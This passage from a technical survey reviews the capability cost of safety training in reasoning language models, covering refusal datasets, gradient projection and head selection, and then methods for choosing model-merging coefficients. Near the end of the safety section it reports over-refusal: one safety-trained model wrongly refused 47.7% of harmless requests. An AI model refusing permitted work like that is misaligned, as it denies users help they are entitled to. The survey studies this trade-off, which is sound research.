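| | DirectRefusal | 34.8% | 1.2% |
| | SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5% |

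DirectRefusal made all three models much safer but lowered their scores by 15 to 23 points. SafeChain lowered scores less but also improved safety less. On LIMO-32B, it lowered the score by 8 points without improving safety. GPQA has only 198 questions here, so the DeepSeek model's one-point loss under SafeChain could easily be chance, but the losses under DirectRefusal are too large to be.

The table doesn't show which dataset reduces capability less at the same level of safety. A shorter run on DirectRefusal might have reached SafeChain's level of safety with less capability lost than in either full run.

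Part of the loss may be a changed habit rather than a lost ability. A model trained to reason only briefly before answering will do badly on competition math even if it still knows the math. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, saw a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy after safety training fell from 91.0% to 24.2% on GSM8K but only from 68.6% to 67.8% on MMLU. Asked for the total number of frogs in two lakes, a trained model replied "66" with no working, when the answer was 81. It also showed no working on another problem, which it got right. The prompt had told it to solve the problem step by step, so a simple request wasn't enough to restore the habit.

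The size of the tax also depends on details of the test. Like Huang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal and measured a GPQA score of 35.4% afterwards. But on the 500-question sample of MATH, Xie and colleagues measured 74.4%, while Huang and colleagues measured 48.8%. Before this training, the model scored about 92% in both papers. The two experiments were nearly the same, so the 26-point gap is a good reason not to rely on any single figure.

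### Adjusting alignment after training

Zhu and colleagues made the strength of preference training adjustable while the model runs. Their method mixes the scores that two models give to each possible next token:

mixed score = λ · (aligned model's score) + (1 − λ) · (starting model's score)

The formula gives the starting model at λ = 0 and the aligned model at λ = 1. It combines the two models' outputs, not their weights, although it looks like weight interpolation.

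Changing λ in the mixture imitates training with a different penalty β. The best model under the preference objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). Dividing by π₀, raising the result to the power λ, and multiplying by π₀ again gives π₀ · exp(λr/β), which is the best model for a penalty of β/λ. So λ = 2 imitates training with half the penalty, and λ = 0.5 with twice the penalty. This is exact for whole answers but approximate when mixing one token at a time, a shortcut from an earlier method called DeRa.

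For example, suppose there are two possible next words, and the polite one has a probability of 20% in the starting model and 50% in the aligned model. The odds of the polite word are then 1 to 4 at λ = 0 and 1 to 1 at λ = 1, so each unit of λ multiplies them by 4. The probability is 33% at λ = 0.5 and 80% at λ = 2. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering multiplies probabilities in the same way.

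Running two models takes a lot of compute, so Zhu and colleagues added one small trainable layer at the bottom of a single model. Their method runs the text through the model with and without this layer, then mixes the two sets of scores. They trained the layer with DPO on preferences about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| λ | Qwen2.5-7B: Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B: Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
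|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 82.2 | 71.4 | 3.6 | 57.0 | 59.8 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 77.8 | 70.8 | 14.0 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 45.1 | 72.7 | 70.4 | 24.4 | 60.7 | 59.9 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 29.8 | 57.9 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 65.5 | 69.3 | 34.3 | 54.7 | 60.0 |

Qwen's GSM8K score fell by 16.7 points between λ = 0 and λ = 2, while its MMLU score fell by only 2.1. The GSM8K score dropped by a similar amount at every step, 3.5 to 5 points, whereas the quadratic rule would predict almost no loss at first. This is probably because the model's GSM8K performance wasn't at a maximum at λ = 0, so the loss has a first-order term. Above λ = 1.5, Qwen's Arena-Hard score stopped improving while its GSM8K score kept falling.

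Llama's GSM8K score rose by almost 4 points at moderate strength, then fell to about 2 points below where it started. This is the pattern of an edit whose first-order effect on the task is helpful. The same training recipe steadily reduced the other model's performance.

Because the preference data contained only single exchanges, Qwen's score on the second question of MT-Bench conversations fell from 7.01 at λ = 0 to 5.58 at λ = 2. When Zhu and colleagues had the model answer the first question at λ = 2 and the second at λ = 0.3, its score on the second question was 7.71. Adjusting the strength after training can thus avoid a loss that would otherwise be permanent.

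### Averaging back toward the starting model

A remedy that takes less compute is to average the weights from before and after alignment. This is the interpolation described earlier, with the starting model at one end. Lin and colleagues studied it in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, first released in 2023, and it has since become a standard baseline.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B models trained on safety data with supervised fine-tuning (SFT, which imitates example answers), with direct preference optimization (DPO), or with one after the other. A higher StrongReject score means a model resists harmful requests better.

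| Model and training | StrongReject: before | After | Averaged | IFEval: before | After | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 56.6 | 97.3 | 77.3 | 67.3 | 57.1 | 64.0 |
| Llama, DPO | 56.6 | 97.7 | 73.2 | 67.3 | 41.2 | 63.4 |
| Llama, both | 56.6 | 99.9 | 83.3 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, SFT | 44.8 | 90.5 | 66.7 | 64.3 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| Qwen, DPO | 44.8 | 63.6 | 50.1 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 62.5 |
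| Qwen, both | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.4 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 60.4 |

In five of the six cases, averaging kept 40% to 62% of the safety gain and left 15% to 37% of the loss in instruction following. The exception is Qwen with DPO, which had lost only about a point before averaging. The other five roughly match the quadratic rule, which predicts that halving a small edit should halve its effect and cut the capability loss to a quarter.

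The averaged models are still much less safe than the fully trained ones. Averaging is a way to choose a lower strength, so a fair test would compare an averaged model with one whose training was stopped early at the same level of safety.

### Removing the harmful part of each update

Gradient projection is meant to keep the full safety effect of training and remove only the part that harms other abilities. At each step, the method computes s, the gradient of the safety loss, and g, the gradient of the loss on a small set of general examples. Moving the weights along −s improves safety, but if that step would also raise the loss on the general examples, the method changes s.

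In a toy model with two weights, suppose the general loss has gradient g = (1, 0) and the safety loss has gradient s = (−3, 4). A gradient descent step of size η on the safety loss raises the general loss by 3η, to first order. Subtracting the part of s that lies along g leaves (0, 4). A step using this gradient still improves safety and, to first order, doesn't change the general loss.

Methods differ in how they handle gradients that agree. If s were (3, 4), the ordinary step would improve both safety and general ability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues would still reduce s to (0, 4), because their method always removes the shared part. PCGrad, an older method, removes it only when the gradients conflict.

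Sun, Zhang and colleagues use two general gradients, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, each from about 200 examples. They recompute these gradients every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT. In Qwen trained with both DPO and SFT, projection raised IFEval from 51.9 to 64.0, almost the original 64.3, and StrongReject rose slightly. But MMLU fell to 70.6, below the 72.1 reached without projection. In Llama, IFEval recovered only to 57.7, and StrongReject fell from 99.9 to 94.5.

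Their headline number makes the benefit look broader than it is. It averages the relative changes on ten tests, and in Qwen projection raised it from 34.0% to 42.7%. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that Qwen nearly always fails, accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained. Qwen scored 3.33% on it before safety training, 0.53% after it and 3.03% with projection. Projection therefore raised the score by only 2.5 points, but that is 75% of the score before safety training.

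Cai and colleagues provide better evidence that projection can protect written reasoning. They trained LoRAs on 10,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Ordinary training lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 87.4% to 20.8%, while PCGrad lowered it only to 71.0%, with almost the same average safety (89.8% against 90.6%). In Qwen, PCGrad kept GSM8K at 88.2%, but safety reached only 77.0%, compared with 88.7% under ordinary training, so part of that protection came from a weaker edit.

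### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues suspect that the training text causes much of the capability loss. Most safety datasets contain reasoning written by another model, and imitating it pulls the target model away from its own way of reasoning. They have the target model rewrite each example before training, with an instruction such as "Express this reasoning in your own words". They keep the original text when the rewrite is too long or turns into comments about the task.

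They tested this on s1.1-7B, which started with an average reasoning accuracy of 57.8% and gave safe answers 38.3% of the time.

| Safety data | Reasoning: original text | Reasoning: rewritten | Safe answers: original text | Safe answers: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

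Rewriting recovered a lot of reasoning ability with very little loss of safety, which makes it one of the better trade-offs among these methods. Why it works is less clear. Rewriting also replaces the fixed short thought in DirectRefusal with more varied ones, and STAR-1, whose examples already contain careful reasoning about safety policies, gained only 3.4 points. The formulaic thoughts may therefore have caused much of the damage, regardless of who wrote them.

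One of Huang and colleagues' results does support the original explanation. SafeChain's reasoning came from a DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek-trained model lost the least capability when trained on it. But that model also gained little safety, so it may have lost less because it changed less.

A second experiment used 600 examples and varied the share that were rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all of them rewritten. In the earlier test, 600 original examples gave 16.4%, so two apparently identical runs differed by almost 13 points. That gap is too small to explain the improvement, but smaller differences in these experiments could be noise.

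QLoRA, which trains a LoRA on top of compressed weights, produced the most striking result. With rewritten data, the model gave safe answers 98.7% of the time and averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above the untrained model's average. That would be a nearly complete safety gain with no alignment tax. But with the original data, the safety rates on all three tests match the untrained model's to the last decimal. Either that run had hardly any effect or the table repeats the baseline figures, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether rewriting made the difference.

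### Training only some attention heads

A transformer layer looks back at earlier tokens through several parallel units called attention heads. Cai and colleagues propose that safety training does most of its damage through a minority of these heads, and that one can find them in advance. They give each head a score

C = (1 − cos(s, g)) / 2 · exp(U − S)

where s and g are the safety and general gradients for that head. U and S are between 0 and 1, and rank how much general accuracy and refusals change when the researchers switch the head off. A head with a cosine of −0.6, U = 0.9 and S = 0.2 scores 0.8 × 2.01, or about 1.6. One with a cosine of 0.2, U = 0.3 and S = 0.8 scores about 0.24 and is a much better place to train.

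They then trained a quarter of the heads and froze the rest. The safety columns average three tests.

| Heads trained | Llama: GSM8K | Safety | Qwen: GSM8K | Safety | Mistral: GSM8K | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 67.2 | 91.0 | 57.3 | 27.8 | 50.1 |
| All | 20.8 | 90.6 | 24.2 | 88.7 | 11.6 | 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 75.7 | 94.4 | 71.4 | 78.6 | 19.4 | 66.1 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 68.8 | 91.8 | 36.2 | 77.3 | 19.0 | 70.2 |
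| Lowest-scoring quarter | 77.2 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 18.8 | 65.1 |

Choosing the right heads clearly helped in Qwen. In Llama, a random quarter of the heads did almost as well as the chosen quarter and was slightly safer. Switching from all the heads to a random quarter recovered 55 points on GSM8K, and choosing the quarter carefully added 1.5. In Mistral, the choice made no difference on GSM8K but helped a great deal on MMLU (47.6 for the lowest-scoring heads, 27.8 for the highest). Most of the benefit on written math therefore seems to come from making a smaller edit.

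Cai and colleagues also report that the scores predict the damage well, with correlations of 0.73 or more. Each correlation was calculated from only four groups of heads, so the correlations alone are weak evidence.

Combining head selection with PCGrad gave the best GSM8K score of any trained Llama model, 82.2%, with safety at 89.7%. But in Qwen, adding PCGrad to a random quarter of the heads lowered GSM8K from 71.4% to 36.2%. This drop is unexpected because PCGrad is meant to protect general ability, and the theory of projection doesn't explain it.

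### Rewards that can be checked

*SAVeR²* combines several of these ideas with reinforcement learning. Sun, Liu and colleagues first fine-tune a reasoning model on 100 safety examples. They then train it on a mixture of harmful requests, math, code and other problems, sampling several answers to each and reinforcing the better ones. A program can check the math and code answers, so the model keeps earning rewards for correct reasoning while it learns to refuse.

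They describe the safety rewards as verifiable too, but GPT-4o assigns them. It checks whether the model's reasoning assesses the request, whether anything in the output is harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the refusal offers something useful. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, reserve the term "verifiable" for a reward from "a simple deterministic function instead of large models". By that definition, only the math and code rewards are verifiable. A model also judges the answers to the other reasoning problems, so those rewards and the safety rewards can reflect the grader's mistakes.

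This method also uses projection, but only when there is a conflict. Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that the first-order tax on the reasoning reward is then never positive. The remaining tax is at most a constant times the sum of η²‖d‖² over all steps, where η is the learning rate and d is the update direction. If ‖d‖ stays the same, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves this bound. The proof assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches. It also covers only the average reward, so performance on other tests can still get worse.

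The measured losses in capability were small. The average capability score rose from 45.9 to 47.4 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 at 7 billion, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 at 14 billion. At 7 billion, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell much more than average capability did, from 39.8% to 33.7%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 166 problems, in which case the model would have solved ten fewer, a difference that could be due to chance.

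Projection wasn't the main reason for the low tax. Without it, the 7B model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on the MATH sample and 32.5% instead of 33.7% on LiveCodeBench. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on a single safety reward also lost only about 4 points on average, though it was less safe.

### Is the tax unavoidable?

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable, at least when safety training comes after reasoning training. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests, and DeepSeek's report on R1 describes a late training stage meant to improve harmlessness and reasoning together.

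The strong version of Huang and colleagues' claim now looks wrong. A single sound run with a large safety gain and no measurable capability loss would refute it, and the 14B *SAVeR²* model comes close. Cross-entropy will still almost certainly rise somewhat, but the rise can be too small to change any test answers, and training on reasoning problems at the same time can offset it.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which math tests don't measure. In *SAVeR²*, the original 7B model wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, and after safety training it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts to the training lowered this to 22.3%, still almost five times the original rate. The safety scores in the main results match those of the version that refuses 47.7%, so the low alignment tax reported there is for a model that many users would find annoying. Whether the tax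 is avoidable therefore depends partly on whether it includes needless refusals, which users would surely count.

### Does the tax disappear in larger models?

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, argues from a comparison of 63 base models in 16 families that the alignment tax turns into a bonus once models are large enough. In the Pythia family, models with better scores on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, had worse scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with a correlation of −0.989. Among larger models from several families, the correlation was positive. The correlation changed sign at about 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia and at 0.12 to 7 billion for other families. Some families trained on carefully selected data never showed a negative correlation.

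These facts about scaling don't measure the alignment tax. Base models have had no alignment training, so they offer no before-and-after comparison. A positive correlation across models is also compatible with a tax on each of them. Suppose a small model scores 40 on both reasoning and truthfulness, and a large one scores 80 on both. If alignment training lowers each model's reasoning score by 10 points and raises its truthfulness score by 10, the small model then scores 30 and 50, and the large one 70 and 90. The correlation is unchanged, even though each model lost 10 points of reasoning.

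Amin extends the claim to 34 recent frontier models, citing a correlation of +0.72 between scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and GPQA. Both tests measure capability, so the correlation shows that models good at one kind of hard problem tend to be good at another.

Measurements at different model sizes are mixed on whether larger models lose less capability. In Sun, Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5, SFT on safety data lowered IFEval by 5.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 7.0 at 7 billion. With DPO, the losses shrank with size, from 6.5 to 2.2 to 1.1 points. Xie and colleagues trained the 7B and 32B versions of s1.1 on DirectRefusal. On the three reasoning tests given to both, the 7B model lost 47 points on average and the 32B model lost 26. Larger models may well lose less, but the 32B model's loss was still large.

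The largest model in any of these experiments is DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. After training with *SAVeR²*, the share of its reasoning that correctly identified the risks in a request rose from 38% to 73%, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. MMLU is the only capability test reported for it alongside these safety results, and Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score barely changed even though its written math score fell sharply.

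## Choosing merge coefficients

The coefficients can matter as much as the merging method. *AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) merged eight image classifiers fine-tuned from the same base model. When all eight task vectors shared one coefficient, average accuracy peaked at 69.1% at 0.3, and a badly chosen coefficient did worse than plain averaging. Giving every layer of every task vector its own coefficient raised average accuracy to 80.1%.

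Methods for finding coefficients differ mainly in the inputs they need. Some need a score for every candidate merge, some need only the models' weights, and some need unlabeled examples.

### Testing many merges

The most direct method is a validation sweep, which builds a merged model for each candidate coefficient, tests it on held-out examples and keeps the best. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026), for example, tries up to 100 coefficients, from 0.1 to 10 in steps of 0.1, and stops early if ten in a row bring no improvement.

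A sweep becomes impractical when each model has its own coefficient. Trying every combination of S values for T models takes Sᵀ tests, so ten values for eight models would take 100 million. If each of the eight models has a separate coefficient for each of 13 groups of layers, there are 104 coefficients to choose.

*CABS+* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary search instead. The search draws six sets of coefficients at random, tests the six merges, moves the center of the random draws toward the best three, and repeats this up to 50 times, so it needs at most 300 tests however many models there are. In a merge of two Qwen2.5-7B models, the average score over six benchmarks was 45.1 with this search, compared with 42.7 with a grid search. Most of the gain came from IFEval, where the score rose from 45.0 to 55.8. One of the two original models already scored 55.9 on that test,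 so the search mostly recovered an ability that the grid-search coefficients had lost. In a merge of two Mistral models, the gain was only 0.2 points.

Another way to save tests is to fit a formula. Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, test each specialist alone and each pair mixed equally, which takes n(n + 1)/2 tests for n models, or 36 for eight. These scores determine a quadratic formula for every other mixture. For two models with weights x and 1 − x, it is

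score(x) = x·y₁ + (1 − x)·y₂ + b·x(1 − x), with b = 4y₁₂ − 2(y₁ + y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the specialists' scores and y₁₂ is the score of the equal mixture. If the specialists score 60 and 64 and the equal mixture scores 70, then b = 32 and the best x is about 0.44.

Jeong and colleagues report that the formula accurately predicted the scores of untested mixtures in two model architectures. But the formula is quadratic, so it can't describe a sudden collapse in scores. The weights also have to add up to 1, so the method divides a fixed total strength between the models and can't weaken every edit at once. In the math and code merge that Lee and colleagues studied, the base model scored higher than either specialist, but weights that add up to 1 can't recover the base model.

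### Coefficients from the weights alone

Si, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *NAN*, derive their coefficients from a problem that is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose there are two tasks, each with a matrix of inputs X and a matrix of correct outputs Y, and a linear model W predicts Y as XW. The best model for task 1 minimizes ‖X₁W − Y₁‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

A₁W₁ = X₁ᵀY₁, where A₁ = X₁ᵀX₁

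and task 2 gives the same equation with its own data. A single model for both tasks should minimize the sum of the two errors, which requires

(A₁ + A₂)W = X₁ᵀY₁ + X₂ᵀY₂

The right-hand side equals A₁W₁ + A₂W₂, so the best shared model is

W* = (A₁ + A₂)⁻¹(A₁W₁ + A₂W₂)

This is a weighted average of the two specialists, with matrices as the weights. Each matrix A measures how much its task uses each direction of the input. For example, if there is a single input and A₁ = 300, A₂ = 100, W₁ = 0.2 and W₂ = 0.6, the first specialist gets 300/400, or three quarters, of the weight, and the shared model is (60 + 60)/400 = 0.3.

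Turning this into a rule for real models takes several further assumptions. If the inputs are equally spread in every direction, each A is roughly the number of training examples n times the identity matrix, so each model's coefficient should be proportional to n. People who publish models often don't reveal n. Si and colleagues therefore assume that more data leads to weights with lower variance, which would make n proportional to 1/‖W‖². They then use the norm rather than its square, for numerical stability:

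αᵢ = (1/‖Wᵢ‖) / (1/‖W₁‖ + … + 1/‖W_m‖)

Norms of 2 and 3 give coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4. The final step multiplies all the coefficients by m/2, where m is the number of models, because they would otherwise be very small in a large merge. For eight models, the coefficients then add up to 4. The derivation doesn't support this scaling, since the weights in the exact solution always add up to the identity matrix. At best, the theory explains the relative sizes of the coefficients, while their total comes from a rule of thumb.

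The assumption about norms is also doubtful. If W is a model's full set of weights, specialists from the same base have almost the same norm, so NAN gives them almost equal coefficients. If W is the task vector, more training may well make it longer. Lee and colleagues' interference score grew during training, which suggests this. NAN would then give the least weight to the model with the most data, the opposite of what the derivation recommends.

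NAN raised the accuracy of task arithmetic on eight image tasks from 69.1% to 70.7%. In a merge of two Llama-2-13B models, one for chat and one for math, it raised the average over four tests from 46.0 to 48.5. All of that gain came from GSM8K, which rose from 52.7 to 64.1, while the other scores stayed the same or fell slightly.

### Estimating the inputs from the weight changes

An older method called RegMean keeps the matrices and applies the exact formula to each layer, calculating A from the layer's inputs on example data. Hameed, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation*, try to recover A without any data. When a layer receives an input z during training, one step of gradient descent changes its weights by −ηgzᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient at the layer's output. If Δ is the total change in the weights and training consisted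 of this one step, then

ΔᵀΔ = η²‖g‖² zzᵀ

The matrix zzᵀ is exactly what this input contributes to A. Hameed and colleagues therefore put ΔᵀΔ in place of A.

With many examples and many steps, the estimate is accurate only if three conditions roughly hold: products between different examples mostly cancel, the size of the gradient is unrelated to the input, and the layer's inputs change little during training. The researchers measured how much error each departure from these conditions caused in one image classifier and found all three errors relatively small. Even then, ΔᵀΔ matches A only up to an unknown factor, which doesn't matter if it is the same for every task.

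Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It*, use the same fact about gradients in a method called WUDI-Merging. They want the merged model's layer to produce the same output as each specialist's layer on that specialist's inputs. They don't have the inputs, but each row of a task vector is approximately a weighted sum of them, so they use the rows as substitutes. For each layer, they look for the merged task vector τ_m that minimizes

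Σᵢ ‖(τ_m − τᵢ)τᵢᵀ‖² / ‖τᵢ‖²

The method starts from the sum of all the task vectors and takes 300 steps of gradient descent. This assumes that fine-tuning was short and gentle enough to leave each layer's inputs nearly unchanged, and that the rows of the task vector cover the inputs that matter.

Without the division by ‖τᵢ‖², this is the same objective that Hameed and colleagues solve with their estimated A. The small difference has large effects. Suppose one task vector is twice as long as another and both are spread evenly over all input directions. The rules then divide the weight as follows:

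| Rule | Longer task vector | Shorter task vector |
|---|---|---|
| NAN, applied to task vectors | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| WUDI-Merging | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Covariance estimation | 4/5 | 1/5 |

All three rules are designed to keep the merged model's outputs close to the right ones for every task, but they are based on different interpretations of a task vector's length. Least squares alone therefore doesn't determine how to divide the strength among the task vectors.

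The results on language models are mixed. Hameed and colleagues merged three versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B that had learned math, coding and instruction following through reinforcement learning. The average score was 49.4 for plain averaging, 53.7 for WUDI-Merging, 54.2 for covariance estimation and 55.1 for TSV-Merge. RegMean, which calculates A from real data, scored 49.4, the same as plain averaging. If covariance estimation did well because it estimates A accurately, RegMean should have done at least as well, so covariance estimation must have succeeded here for some other reason.

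WUDI-Merging kept 91.5% of the specialist models' performance on average in a Llama-2-13B merge, compared with 87.2% for the best alternative. But it kept only 58% of the code specialist's score on HumanEval. It can also fail on simple merges. When Liu and colleagues merged two RoBERTa text classifiers, WUDI-Merging averaged 59.5%, while task arithmetic averaged 80.2%.

### Why some papers find that 1 is the best coefficient

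Sui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CORAM*, propose a rule for the total strength. If N task vectors have the same length and are perpendicular, their average is shorter than each of them by a factor of √N. Multiplying the average by √N therefore makes the merged edit as long as a typical task vector. The rule is

λ = κ√N

where κ is about 1.15 if the specialists moved a similar distance from the base model and about 0.5 if the distances were very different. In four sets of models, the rule came within 0.72 points of the best coefficient from a sweep. However, the researchers found the two values of κ by running sweeps on the same base models, so this is partly a measure of how well they fitted the rule.

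For five models, the rule gives a λ of about 2.57. Because λ multiplies the average of the task vectors, each one is scaled by only about 0.51. The same reasoning roughly explains why 0.3 was the best coefficient for the eight image classifiers, where λ multiplies a sum. Eight perpendicular task vectors would need a coefficient of 1/√8, or about 0.35, to produce an edit as long as one of them.

Other papers report that the best coefficient is close to 1 once a method has reduced interference. One such method is TSV-Merge, which *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes in detail. It splits each layer's task vector into separate directions, keeps the strongest ones, makes the directions of different tasks perpendicular, and adds them up. TSV-Merge worked best with a coefficient of exactly 1. Cheng and colleagues found that WUDI-Merging worked best at about 1.

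The least-squares solution shows why this could happen. Suppose a layer has two inputs, and task 1 uses only the first and task 2 only the second. The exact formula then takes the first specialist's weights for the first input and the second specialist's for the second. Each edit applies at full strength to the input its task uses, without affecting the other task. The closer a method comes to separating the edits this way, the less reason there is to weaken them.

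But both results come from image classifiers based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The sweeps measured accuracy only on the merged tasks, so they don't show whether a coefficient of 1 preserves other abilities or the quality of long answers. Hameed and colleagues got good results on OLMo using TSV-Merge with a coefficient of 1, although they took that value from earlier work. When Hitit and colleagues merged public Llama and Qwen models, TSV-Merge scored below the unedited base.

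A coefficient of 1 can also move the weights much farther than one task vector would. With eight equally long task vectors, TSV-Merge at 1 can move the weights up to √8, or about 2.8, times as far. Task arithmetic at 0.3 moves them only about 0.85 times as far as one vector would, if the eight vectors are perpendicular.

### Using unlabeled examples to make the model more confident

AdaMerging, the method that reached 80.1%, chooses its coefficients by making the merged model more certain of its answers. If a classifier gives class c the probability p_c, the entropy of its prediction is

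H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Yang and colleagues use gradient descent to lower the average entropy of the model's predictions on unlabeled test images, changing only the coefficients. A prediction of 90% for one class and 10% for another has an entropy of 0.33, and an even split has 0.69. They justify this method by showing that images with lower entropy tended to have lower prediction errors on all eight tasks.

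A confident model can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same answer with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, even when that answer is wrong.

A language model makes a new prediction for every token, so the method needs adapting. *CoMerge* (2026) has the merged model write a response to each prompt, then lowers the average entropy of its next-token predictions. This average can be low because the text is repetitive, as can a model's perplexity on its own answers. Lee and colleagues tested a version of AdaMerging on their math and code merge, using 128 unlabeled texts to choose a coefficient for each layer. With the overall coefficient c at 0.5, the merged model scored 51.6, about two points better than the plain average but still far below the base model. It matched their repair method only after they also tuned c by hand.

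AdaMerging also needs a lot of memory because it stores every task vector and each layer's intermediate results. For a merge of two Mistral models, Liu and colleagues measured 66.7 GB for AdaMerging and 16.0 GB for their evolutionary search.

*SimMerge* (Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues, 2026) also uses unlabeled examples to predict which models to merge, in which order and by which method, but not which coefficients to use.

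### Forecasting a merge from a derivative

AdaMerging has to run the merged model again after every change to the coefficients. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, ask whether a derivative could predict the effect of a merge instead. Let z_A(θ) be the scores that a model with weights θ gives to the possible answers on some unlabeled examples from task A. If θ_A is the model fine-tuned on task A and someone adds α times the task vector τ_B to it, the new scores are approximately

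z_A(θ_A + ατ_B) ≈ z_A(θ_A) + αJ_A(θ_A)τ_B

The matrix J_A contains the derivative of every score on task A with respect to every weight. The product J_Aτ_B measures how fast those scores change as the weights move along τ_B. Software can calculate this product without building J_A, which would be enormous. Kunda and colleagues used the same kind of expansion to approximate a weight edit with a steering vector.

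Hidekel and Raviv tested the forecast on a CLIP model with six image tasks, which give 30 ordered pairs. They compared it with the simplest possible prediction, that adding τ_B leaves accuracy on task A unchanged. These are the average errors in predicted accuracy, in percentage points:

| α | Forecast | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 2.38 | 4.70 |

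The forecast halves the error, but at α = 0.2 there was hardly any error to remove because only 1% of the model's answers changed. The forecast is more useful for finding which answers will change. At α = 0.2, it flagged 82% of the answers that changed, and 79% of the answers it flagged did change. Among the same number of answers chosen because the model was least sure about them, 57% changed.

### Why it matters where the derivative is taken

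The forecast fails almost completely if the derivatives are calculated at the base model θ₀, a convenient choice because all the specialists share it. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual score changes averaged 0.95 with derivatives from θ_A and 0.12 with derivatives from θ₀.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is the product of two weights, u and v, and τ_B raises u by 1. Adding τ_B with coefficient α then changes the score by αv. If v is −1 in the base model, the forecast based on that model is a drop of 0.2 at α = 0.2. But if fine-tuning on task A has changed v to 2, the score rises by 0.4.

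The failure depends more on how much of the fine-tuning on task A the move undoes than on distance. When Hidekel and Raviv moved from θ_A in a random direction, as far away as θ₀ is, derivatives from the new point still gave a similarity of 0.95. Tilting that direction halfway toward θ₀ reduced the similarity to 0.35. The derivatives also rotate early in training, by 45 degrees after about 16 steps in a typical run of 2,000. They therefore have to come from the model that will receive the edit, including when that model is a scaled version of θ_A.

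### Complete merges need more than one reading

A complete merge moves the weights much further, and the derivative changes along the way. Hidekel and Raviv predicted the accuracy of merges made by five methods, first using only the derivative at θ_A and then using the average of the derivatives at one quarter and three quarters of the way from θ_A to the merged model. The errors are again in percentage points.

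| Merging method | One reading | Two readings |
|---|---|---|
| RegMean | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Iso-C | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Iso-CTS | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| TIES | 11.8 | 3.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 11.3 | 3.1 |

The function w³ shows why the second reading helps so much. It rises by 7 as w goes from 1 to 2. Its derivative at w = 1 predicts a rise of only 3, while the average of its derivatives at 1.25 and 1.75 predicts 6.94.

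The forecast saves time when someone wants to compare many sets of coefficients, because the same readings work for all of them. For a single merge, building it and running it on the same examples would be quicker and give the exact answer. In a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, one reading took about 2.4 times as long as running the model normally.

### LR-Merge

Hidekel and Raviv use this in a method called LR-Merge, which starts from an existing merge and improves its coefficients:

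1. Each specialist labels 256 unlabeled examples from its own task.
2. Another method, such as RegMean or TIES, provides the starting merge.
3. At that merge, the software calculates how the scores on each task respond to each task vector. There are separate derivatives for 13 groups of layers, so six tasks need 6 × 6 × 13 = 468.
4. The method treats these derivatives as constant. The predicted scores for any coefficients are then the current scores plus each derivative times the change in its coefficient.
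5. It finds the coefficients whose predicted scores best match the specialists' labels, with a penalty for moving far from the current merge.
6. It moves to the new merge and repeats steps 3 to 5 once.

The predicted scores are linear in the coefficients, so the problem in step 5 is convex, which means it has a single lowest point and the search can't get stuck anywhere else. The penalty and the second round are needed because the derivatives are accurate only near the coefficients where they were computed.

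| Starting merge | Number of tasks | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegMean | 8 | 80.7% | 82.7% |
| Iso-C | 8 | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| TIES | 6 | 77.1% | 86.1% |
| RegMean | 20 | 71.1% | 77.3% |
| AdaRank | 8 | 86.6% | 86.3% |

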